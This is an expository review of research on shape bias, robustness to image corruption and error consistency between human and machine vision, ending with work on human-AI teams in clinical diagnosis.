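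Across all 48 networks, skill with coarse structure correlated only with robustness to attack. Without the adversarially trained networks, it correlated moderately with every measure except ordinary accuracy. Skill with fine detail correlated with better results on every measure except robustness to attack. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human vision, because a network that copied it closely would lose this skill. However, the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a point, and even the network best at using fine detail recognised only 9% of images from it on average. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that such detail may reflect quirks of the datasets. Networks also differ from people in the range of detail sizes they are sensitive to, but this range explained little of the variation in results.

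Shape bias did not correlate with corruption robustness, so it is a poor guide to which ResNet-50 will cope with corruption. This doesn't prove that shape bias has no effect, because a study of this kind cannot establish causation. Other differences in training could create or hide a correlation.

### Mixed architectures

Shape bias predicts robustness much better when the architecture varies. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) ranked 43 classifiers with varied architectures by shape-bias score and by average accuracy on corrupted images. The two rankings correlated at 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Shape bias could therefore help someone choose among trained networks.

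Another score did better still. Heinert and colleagues made one version of each test image with the texture smoothed away and another in which random fragments of the picture replaced its layout. With Q_S and Q_T for a network's accuracy on these shape and texture versions, and Q_O for its accuracy on the originals, the score is

(Q_S + Q_T) / (2 × Q_O)

This measure correlated with corruption robustness at 0.95. Skill with texture raises a network's score on it but lowers the shape-bias score. For example, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had a lower shape bias than one version of CLIP (0.35 against 0.56) but averaged higher on the corrupted images (78% against 70%).

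The figure of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because smoothing and shuffling also damage images, and accuracy on some damaged images should predict accuracy on others. The result also reversed in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene. A version of shape bias correlated with robustness at about 0.65 on each of two datasets, and the combined score at about 0.48, which suggests that texture matters less for this task.

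### Gains on style, losses on noise

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over kinds of image changes that affect shape-biased networks differently. Golpayegani and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories for each of 39 augmentations, including blur, rain, rotation and changes of brightness. They tested every network on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets changed the style of the images, for example to sketches or silhouettes, and the other twelve mostly added noise, blur or similar degradation. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five style sets and fell on the other twelve.

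This evidence is only suggestive. Golpayegani and colleagues present fitted curves without correlation coefficients, and one of their five style sets consists of the same cue-conflict images used to calculate the shape-bias score. A network that gives more shape answers on those images will almost automatically score higher on both measures.

Some of the most useful augmentations had no obvious connection with texture. Shifting pictures sideways raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group, from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group, and from 89.1% to 92.2% on ordinary photographs. ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle, so the shift supplies a kind of variety that the training set lacks. (The augmented training sets were also twice the size of the original, which may account for part of the gain.)

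The best case for shape bias as a cause of robustness comes from a method that uses no stylized images. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, suppressed texture inside the network during training. Their method randomly switches off the network's responses to small patches of the image. It more often chooses patches that resemble their neighbours, such as fur, than patches that stand out, such as those with an edge or corner, so the network learns to manage without texture. Afterwards they removed the suppression and briefly retrained the network on ordinary images.

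A ResNet-50 trained this way on photographs alone improved from 37% to 54% accuracy on sketches and from 34% to 41% on cartoons. On a separate set of mildly corrupted photographs, the method raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 69.6% but lowered it under defocus blur from 66.0% to 62.5%. The method gave slight protection against the weakest attacks and practically none against stronger ones. Shi and colleagues say accuracy falls under blur because blur distorts shapes, while most other corruptions mainly damage texture.

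Switching off responses is a common way to improve networks, so these gains might have had nothing to do with texture. In a test of learning new bird species from single examples, however, switching off responses at random raised accuracy only from 35.2% to 35.5%, while targeting repetitive patches raised it to 37.9%. Suppressing texture does seem to help, at least on that task. But when Shi and colleagues strengthened the suppression, accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches rose and then fell, and the best balance between shape and texture, which they call a "sweet spot", was different for each.

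### Shape as one ingredient

Gavrikov and Keuper point out that a trait that cannot predict robustness by itself may still help in combination with others. Shape bias could even be necessary for robustness without predicting which models are robust. This is a better defense of shape bias than disputing individual experiments.

Skill with shape could cause robustness even in a population of networks where shape bias does not predict it. Suppose one network recognises 60% of shapes and 60% of textures, while another recognises 60% of shapes and 20% of textures. Their shape-bias scores would be 0.50 and 0.75. Both benefit equally from their skill with shape when a corruption destroys texture, but the first does better when a corruption destroys outlines, because it recognises more textures. The first network is therefore more robust, despite its lower shape bias.

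The reply fits the success of Heinert's combined score and the sweet spot that Shi and colleagues found. It also fits the finding of Mummadi and colleagues that blended images, which restored the photograph's own texture, gave the best result. But accepting it means giving up much of the original proposal. If robustness comes from skill with several cues, a developer should improve a network's recognition of shape without weakening its use of texture, and a human-like score of 0.96 is no longer the aim. The reply is also untestable unless it names the other ingredients, because its defenders could say that any shape-biased network that failed had lacked something else.

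### Training for the score

Even a shape-bias score that predicts robustness well can stop predicting it once developers train networks to raise the score. When nobody has aimed at shape bias, a high score is evidence about how the network was built and trained. For example, the network may have seen a great variety of images, which may also have made it robust. A developer who aims at the score can raise it without that variety, so the score may rise without a gain in robustness.

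In Mummadi's experiment, stylizing photographs raised shape answers from 11 to 34 and accuracy on corrupted images by 13 points. The edge-map network gave even more shape answers, 46, but was less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. Someone who knew only the first result might reasonably have used shape answers as a proxy for robustness, and would then have wrongly preferred edge maps to stylized photographs.

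How much accuracy a developer loses by selecting for shape bias depends on how the bias is measured. Choosing the network with the most shape answers in that experiment would have given 71.6% accuracy on corrupted images, more than seven points below the best network. Choosing by the standard ratio would have selected the network trained on stylized photographs, which was only 1.3 points below the best. The ratio did better here because stylization happened to produce its highest value. But it would still have ranked the edge-map network far above the ordinary one.

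Replacing shape bias with a better predictor does not remove the danger that training will raise the score without improving robustness. Heinert's combined score has predicted robustness well in networks that were not trained to raise it. Training a network on smoothed and shuffled pictures could raise that score too, perhaps with little benefit in fog or snow. The safeguard is to test the finished network on kinds of image damage that were not used to train it or to choose between candidates.

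## Equal accuracy with different errors

The experiments on shape bias mostly counted how many images a network got right, but two observers can get the same number right and miss different images. Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 blurred photographs correctly. If they miss the same 20, they probably find the same things difficult, but if they miss different ones, they probably recognise objects in different ways.

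If networks could become as robust as people only by processing images as people do, then networks that match human accuracy on distorted images should also make human-like mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure for this comparison called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether two raters agree more often than chance would predict.

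The calculation needs only a record of whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement happens by chance, because two observers who are usually right will usually be right together. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

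Error consistency is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two observers make errors on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance. A negative kappa means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

Suppose the person and the network, each right on 80 of the 100 photographs, agree on 72 of them. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.125. Their 72% agreement is barely above the 68% that two unrelated observers with the same accuracy would reach. The person and the network share 6 of their 20 errors, compared with 4 expected by chance.

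Two equally accurate observers would have a kappa of 0.125 if one copied an eighth of the other's responses and produced the rest independently (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

Kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, so someone who calls a cat a dog and someone who calls it a bicycle count as agreeing. It also can't reach 1 when the two observers' accuracies differ. A high kappa would not prove that two observers work alike. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can follow different procedures and always produce the same list. A low kappa is more informative, but only when compared with the agreement between people, whose errors are partly random.

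### Networks that fail on the same images

For the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues reused the responses of the ten people in the original cue-conflict experiment, who had also classified line drawings and silhouettes. They compared these responses with those of sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors on the cue-conflict images or the line drawings, although they did on silhouettes.

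The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Polling several other networks will therefore miss many of one network's mistakes, because the networks will often be wrong together.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain. It had the best results yet on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to primate vision. Its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore resemble the brain on one set of measures and still make many of the same mistakes as a standard classifier.

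People were more accurate than the networks on all three kinds of altered image, so the low kappas might have meant only that the networks were not yet very good.

### Models overtake people

That explanation became harder to defend a year later. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, recording 85,120 human responses. Five sets contained sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylized photographs. The other twelve applied changes such as noise, blur, rotation and reduced contrast, many at several strengths. Several people saw each image, so the team could compare people's errors image by image.

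The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. All five of these remove fine texture or make it misleading, so a defender of shape bias can fairly point out that people kept their lead where shape should help most. (Stylized photographs also have misleading texture, but models won on those.)

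The table shows some of the results, averaged over all 17 sets. Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained partly on labels generated by another network.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, larger training set | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
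| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

The large vision transformer and Noisy Student were more accurate than people overall, Noisy Student by a wide margin. But Noisy Student's errors differed from people's about as much as AlexNet's did, even though AlexNet got barely half as many images right as Noisy Student.

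Whether more accurate models made more human-like errors depended on the images. They almost always did on the five sets where people outperformed the models, but not on the other twelve. This is possibly because a silhouette has few cues besides its outline, so any observer who does well has to use it, while a noisy or faded photograph leaves more cues to choose from.

Most models, whatever their design, still failed on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that work in those photographs but not in general. If so, models that share a training set should make more similar errors than models that share a design. On line drawings, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet had a kappa of 0.68, while two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on stylized images, had a kappa of only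 0.10. On silhouettes, however, the figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so changing the training images does not always change which images a network gets wrong.

### How certain the difference is

Kappa is a noisy statistic. In the worked example, two unrelated observers who were each right on exactly 80 of 100 images would share six or more errors about one time in six. Many conditions in the 2021 study had only a few hundred images.

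Klein and colleagues estimated the noise by redrawing the recorded trials at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every score. They did this 10,000 times. People remained more consistent with each other than models were with people, so the main finding held. But every model's range of plausible scores overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, CLIP kept first place, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, on images hard enough to lower accuracy to about 75%.

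The differences in the table's last column are therefore too small to show that Noisy Student's errors are less human-like than a ResNet-50's. Still, a 27-point gain in accuracy came with no visible gain in error consistency.

An average over 17 sets can also mislead because it mixes slightly altered images with almost unrecognisable ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 2021 human data by difficulty. For each distortion at each strength, they measured how far people's accuracy fell below its level on unaltered images, relative to the normal spread on those unaltered images. They then used a clustering method to sort these conditions into four groups. They left the hardest group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing on those images.

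They also measured how often two observers who both get an image wrong choose the same wrong category. This second measure is useful because, at low contrast, people agreed closely on which images they could not recognise but seldom on what to call them instead.

No model came close to agreeing with people as well as people agreed with each other on the two measures combined. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text as CLIP does, came closest overall. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but less human-like on very difficult ones.

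The result for moderate difficulty seems to conflict with the idea that human-like vision means relying on shape, because convolutional networks have a reputation for relying on texture. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may also use texture while it is still visible, or that texture and shape may lead to the same answer in most pictures. They can't tell whether the differences between model families come from architecture or training. Their analysis uses the same people's responses as the 2021 finding, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

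### People at a glance

In the 2021 study, "more accurate than people" means more accurate than people who saw each image only briefly. As in the cue-conflict experiment, each image was followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, here after 200 milliseconds. Most classifiers process an image in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain has feedback connections and can keep working on an image after it disappears. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

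Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that humans recognize objects in unusual poses better than deep networks do, given enough time. Outside the laboratory, someone who sees an overturned chair can look at it for as long as they like, so a test that shows each image only briefly may understate how robust people are.

Viewing time also affects which aspects of human vision an engineer should copy. The human shape-bias score of 0.96 comes from brief exposures too. If people recognise oddly posed objects by processing the image for longer, a network that copied only the shape preference they show at a glance would not gain that ability.

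### More training images

In the 2021 study, the largest gains in accuracy came from more training data. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, a training set larger than ImageNet predicted both higher accuracy on the altered images and more human-like errors. Transformer architecture had no significant effect of its own on accuracy.

But training on more data did not reliably make a model's errors more human-like. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images was 12 points more accurate than the standard one, but its error consistency with humans (kappa) was almost the same. Noisy Student and CLIP had very different kappas even though their training sets were similar in size.

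Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what made CLIP different. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so CLIP might have learned from better ones. To test this, they had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the network became no more robust. Learning from captions was not enough either, because a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the altered images. CLIP's advantage seems to depend on combining captions with a transformer.

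The gains from large training sets may also come from training on distortions like those in the tests, rather than from a better ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Many pictures from the web are blurred, grainy or badly compressed, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of them may do well on blurred test images because its training data included blur. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of their stranger distortions, but likely to include greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

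### Distortions that models had not seen

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark LAION-C to rule that explanation out. LAION is a huge collection of web images that developers use to train vision models. Li and colleagues easily found pictures in it with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C, so they invented six distortions too artificial to be common even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 categories.

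Nineteen people classified 11,400 of these images in the laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each one, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments, and another two seconds to answer. The table compares the participants with EVA-G, a large vision transformer with the highest average of the models listed.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA-G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
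| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Glitches: strips of the image shift sideways and colours separate | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Checkerboard: squares become much lighter or darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
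| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines different people. EVA-G still beat this composite by an average of 12 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose systems from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images, also above the average person.

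These results make it unlikely that all of the models' progress comes from having seen the test distortions in training. People also did not regain their lead on these images when given 2.5 seconds to view them. This is compatible with the finding on unusual poses, because extra time may help people recognize an object from a strange angle but do little when the object is hidden under stickers.

EVA-G was roughly level with people on mosaics, lines and glitches, so its higher average came entirely from the other three distortions. In one of these, stickers covered 66% to 92% of the object, depending on their number. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise such images partly from the background that remains visible. A model might identify a hidden boat from the water around it, which would count as correct but show little about how well the model recognises boats.

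The evidence about errors is weaker than the evidence about accuracy. Li and colleagues report kappas between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that models use different strategies from people. But only one person saw each image, so the study doesn't measure how much people agree with each other on these distortions. A kappa of 0.4 could therefore be far below the agreement between people or close to it.

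### Accuracy without human-like errors

In the 2021 study, Noisy Student and the large vision transformer were more accurate on distorted images than people who saw them only briefly. But people's errors matched one another's, image by image, much more closely than either model's errors matched people's. An engineer who wants accuracy on these distortions, such as noise or fading, therefore does not have to make a network err as people do.

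These results show that copying human vision is not the only approach that works, but they do not show that copying it would fail. None of the models weighted cues as people do, so we cannot infer from them how robust a network that did would be. People still outperformed the models on five sets, which is consistent with the view that models lack shape recognition.

Xu and colleagues give another reason to care about human-like errors. People's accuracy falls gradually as images get worse, while models do very well on some distortions and very badly on others. A model that makes human-like errors may be using the same dependable features as people. This is plausible, but they did not test whether models with more human-like errors are more accurate on new kinds of distortion.

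High accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't settle that question in the models' favour either. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Adversarially trained networks, for example, do badly on rotated images. The distortions in LAION-C change how a scene looks but leave the object in its usual surroundings. If a model recognises a covered boat by the water around it, it could misidentify a boat parked in a driveway.

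## Accuracy beyond the human level and errors like people's

A model that is more accurate than people must get some images right that people get wrong. Each of those images counts as a disagreement under error consistency, which measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images. Superhuman accuracy and human-like errors therefore become harder to combine as accuracy rises.

### The ceiling on error consistency

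Suppose a person names 72 of 100 distorted photographs correctly and a model names 80. They agree most often if the model gets all of the person's 72 right and 8 more besides, which makes 92 agreements. Two unrelated observers with these accuracies would agree on 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20 of the images, or 0.632. The highest possible kappa is therefore

(0.92 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) = 0.78

For a person with accuracy h and a model with a higher accuracy m, the same steps give

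highest kappa = 2h(1 − m) / (h + m − 2hm)

With the person still at 72%, the ceiling is 0.44 for a model at 90% and about 0.24 for a model at 95%. The ceiling is 0 for a perfect model because it makes no errors to compare.

The model with 95% accuracy reaches a kappa of 0.24 only if all five of its errors are on images that the person also got wrong. Even then, its kappa is well below 0.43, the average between two people on the 2021 benchmark. So a low kappa doesn't by itself show that a very accurate model fails on images that people get right.

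These ceilings apply to one person and one model on one set of images. The benchmark averages kappa over several people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over 17 sets, and averaging can obscure large mismatches. Suppose people get 90% right under mild noise and 50% under heavy noise, while a model gets 70% right under both. Both average 70%, but the ceiling on kappa is 0.41 under mild noise and 0.60 under heavy noise, so the model's average kappa cannot exceed about 0.51.

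Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies are closer to one another than to models' accuracies, which alone should make people agree more with one another than with models. They suggest comparing models on images that people get right half of the time. They interpret kappa as a measure of copying, and on these images it equals the share of a person's results that the model copies, whatever the model's accuracy.

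### Imagen and its small pictures

In 2023 the most human-like scores came from a program that nobody had trained to classify. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three image generators into classifiers. One was Imagen, a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise. The researchers added noise to a test picture and had Imagen restore it once for each category, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose restoration came closest to the original picture as the answer.

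Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model until then. It got 71% of the altered images right, about as many as people did. The result mattered to vision scientists because an old theory holds that the brain recognises things by modelling how the world produces images. If generating pictures made Imagen human-like, that would support the theory.

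Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training leads a model to ignore fine texture. When they added similar noise to a ResNet-50's training and test images, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78. They concluded that diffusion-style training was a crucial factor, though they allowed for others. But the network's accuracy on the altered images fell from 56% to 43%, and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. The noise could therefore explain Imagen's shape bias but not its human-like errors.

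Wolff and colleagues noticed that the version of Imagen in the study takes pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, while most classifiers take 224 × 224. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, as blurring does, and both are forms of low-pass filtering. Perhaps Imagen made human-like errors because it never received the detail that other models use.

To test this, they altered the test images for an ordinary classifier, a large OpenCLIP model, without retraining it. They either shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it again, or blurred it at full size. The table gives their results, with the best blur they found.

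| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73 |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's level. Blurring halved the gap Imagen had left between models and people, and also lowered accuracy by six points, to the human average.

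Blurring raised shape bias and error consistency for almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tried, not just OpenCLIP. Shape bias kept rising as the blur got stronger, while error consistency usually peaked and then declined. With blurring, a ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 without the special training that had taken the ResNet-50 to 0.78. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail cut accuracy drastically and gave low error consistency, so not every loss of information makes a model more human-like.

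### Why blur helps

A model resembles the people in the benchmark more when given blurred pictures, even though those people saw sharp ones. Wolff and colleagues explain this by what reaches the visual cortex. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and the first stages of neural processing discard more detail. People's sensitivity to fine detail also depends on viewing time, and it is relatively low in a 200-millisecond glimpse.

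Psychologists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest stripes a person can detect at each level of fineness. The blur that worked best for OpenCLIP roughly matches this function for a 200-millisecond glimpse. On this account, the blur gives the model about as much detail as people had.

Wolff and colleagues chose the best blur on the benchmark itself and trained the learned filter on all of the benchmark's images, so the scores of 0.37 and 0.38 may be slightly too high. But error consistency was still 0.365 when they used the contrast sensitivity function directly as the filter. That function came from measurements published in 1979, so it was not fitted to the benchmark.

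The explanation is convincing for OpenCLIP and plausible for Imagen, though Wolff and colleagues did not test it directly by running Imagen on larger pictures. It does not cover the other two generators that Jaini and colleagues studied. Stable Diffusion took images of 512 × 512 pixels and Parti took 256 × 256, yet they had shape biases of 0.93 and 0.92, so something other than small pictures must have produced those biases. However, their error consistency was only 0.26 and 0.23, below that of OpenCLIP on sharp images. Generative training may still encourage reliance on shape, but these results give little sign that it leads to human-like errors.

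The method that came closest to human errors withholds information from the model, and the model becomes less accurate. It copies a limit on what people can see at a glance, which is useful for studying human vision but gives engineers little reason to build the same limit into a machine vision system.

### The trade-off curve

Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of accuracy and kappa that a model could achieve on the benchmark. For each condition and each possible number of correct answers, they worked out which images an imaginary model should get right to maximise its average kappa with the people tested. These are roughly the images that most people got right. The researchers then combined the results across conditions.

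The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an accuracy of about 67%, a little below the human average. Above that accuracy, the highest possible consistency falls, reaching 0 at 100%. The peak is higher than the 0.43 between two people because each person makes some errors that the others don't. A model that follows the majority avoids those errors, so it can agree with each person more than people agree with one another.

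No real model is near this curve. Blurred OpenCLIP has a kappa of 0.37 at 72% accuracy, so its errors could become much more human-like without any loss of accuracy. A model can also match people's accuracy without making similar errors, as the large vision transformer in the 2021 study showed.

Wolff and colleagues think the conflict has another cause besides the arithmetic. In their view, a machine that beats people must use features that people do not, so its behaviour should diverge from theirs. This seems too strong. People's errors are partly random, so a machine could apply exactly the features that people use, without lapses of attention, and be more accurate than any of them. Its kappa would still be lower for arithmetic reasons, but its remaining errors would fall on images that people find hard.

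### More shape bias, same errors

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, which had the highest shape bias of any model at the time. Its shape bias is 0.87, far above OpenCLIP's 0.60 on sharp images, but the two models have almost the same accuracy (80% for ViT-22B and 78% for OpenCLIP) and error consistency (0.26 and 0.28). The difference in error consistency, measured as kappa, is within the noise that Klein and colleagues found. If human-like cue weighting brought robustness or human-like errors, ViT-22B should have a clear lead in at least one of them. The two models differ in design and training data, so this isn't a controlled test.

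The ViT-22B paper reports records for accuracy on altered images, shape bias and error consistency, but not all for the same model. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the network at different image sizes. Jaini and colleagues list the scores of all three.

| Image size in final training (pixels) | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 83.7 | 0.197 |
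| 384 | 79.8 | 0.258 |
| 560 | 63.9 | 0.281 |

The most accurate version made the least human-like errors, and the least accurate version made the most human-like ones. Two observers with accuracies of 72% and 83.7% could reach a kappa of up to 0.67, so this ceiling alone does not explain a score of 0.197.

Shape bias and error consistency can move in opposite directions. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered images increased a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less like people's. The same training also increased a vision transformer's shape bias, with no significant change in how closely its errors matched people's. A developer who wants human-like errors therefore has to measure error consistency directly.

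### Foreseeing errors and catching them

Making a model's errors more human-like lowers its accuracy, at least with the best method so far, so such errors need some other advantage to be worth having. One possible advantage is that people can foresee them. Drivers know that fog makes it hard to see. If a car's camera system also fails in fog, they will know when to take over, and engineers will know which conditions to test. People have no reason to be careful when a scene looks easy on a clear afternoon, so they would be unprepared if the system failed then.

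This argument is reasonable for kinds of situation, but it does not carry over to single images. A person who makes the same mistake as the machine on an image will approve the machine's answer. People can catch an error only when they get right what the machine got wrong, and that never happens if their error consistency with the machine is perfect.

The benchmark measures the errors people make at a glance, so a machine with similar errors might be easy to supervise. A supervisor with ten seconds to look could notice mistakes that the same person would make in a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues tested only the short viewing time, partly because people who look for longer make fewer and more erratic mistakes, which leaves little to compare.

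A supervisor can also foresee errors that don't resemble human ones, as long as they follow a pattern. All three generators that Jaini and colleagues tested were much worse than people at recognising rotated images. This weakness is not human-like, but a supervisor could easily learn about it and turn pictures upright before giving them to the model.

### What a second judge adds

The opposing argument is that a machine is most useful when its errors differ from people's. Suppose a person and a machine each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors are identical, both are wrong on 20% of the images and the machine adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

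For a pair like this, the share of images that both get wrong is 4% plus 16% times kappa, so it rises as errors become more human-like. It would be 8.5% at OpenCLIP's original kappa of 0.28 and 9.9% at the 0.37 that OpenCLIP reached with blurred images.

But 4% is only the best case. With independent errors, both are right on 64% of the images and only one is right on 32%. If they settle those disagreements by tossing a coin, their accuracy is 80%, no better than either alone. Always choosing the right answer would raise it to 96%, and always choosing the wrong one would lower it to 64%. Different errors therefore improve accuracy only if the choice of whose answer to trust is better than chance.

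Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used a statistical model to resolve disagreements about what an image showed. They added noise at four strengths to 1,200 photographs, using the same 16 categories as the cue-conflict experiment. Each of 145 people classified 200 of the noisy images and rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks also classified the images. The statistical model learned from images with known answers how reliable each person or network was at each level of confidence, then combined their classifications in pairs.

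When the person and the network were about equally accurate, a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Adding a network somewhat less accurate than a person could help more than adding a second person. Mixed pairs had this advantage because their members' underlying confidence in each label was less correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

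Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a machine's advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, which they note is the opposite of what a scientist modelling human vision wants. But AlexNet was so much less accurate than people that pairing it with a person did not always beat a pair of people. Their mathematics also implies that a higher correlation between two judges can help when one is much better than the other.

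Developers can also directly train systems to differ from people. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained systems to concentrate on cases that are hard for people and to request human help on cases that are hard for the machine. On one scientific task and one medical task, the resulting human-machine teams outperformed both people and machines working alone.

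### Clinicians with machine advice

In those experiments, software combined the judgements or decided when to consult a person, but in a hospital the doctor usually makes the final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven sets of diagnoses in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the machine alone.

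The first three columns below show accuracies. The others, calculated from counts that Campagner and colleagues published, show the error consistency between clinicians and machine, how often clinicians who were wrong switched to the machine's correct answer, and how often clinicians who were right kept their answer when the machine was wrong. An asterisk marks the studies in which the team outperformed both the clinicians and the machine.

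| Study | Clinicians alone (%) | Machine alone (%) | Together (%) | Error consistency | Took correct advice (%) | Resisted wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 0.04 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 0.34 | 41 | 86 |
| Spinal X-rays* | 79 | 78 | 88 | 0.01 | 81 | 90 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 0.15 | 37 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 0.37 | 34 | 85 |
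| Endoscopy, colitis* | 83 | 80 | 84 | 0.13 | 34 | 78 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal* | 77 | 73 | 80 | 0.36 | 77 | 64 |

Error consistency doesn't distinguish the teams that gained accuracy from those that didn't. The clinicians' errors were almost unrelated to the machine's on both the knee scans and the spinal X-rays, but only the X-ray team gained accuracy. On the knee scans, either the clinician or the machine, or both, was right in 95% of cases, but the final decisions were right in 77%.

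Campagner and colleagues derive a condition for a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone. They assume that when the two agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The team then beats the machine only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. The team beats the person only if giving way to the machine is right more often than wrong. In the knee study, radiologists overruled the machine 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases, so the machine alone would have done better than the team.

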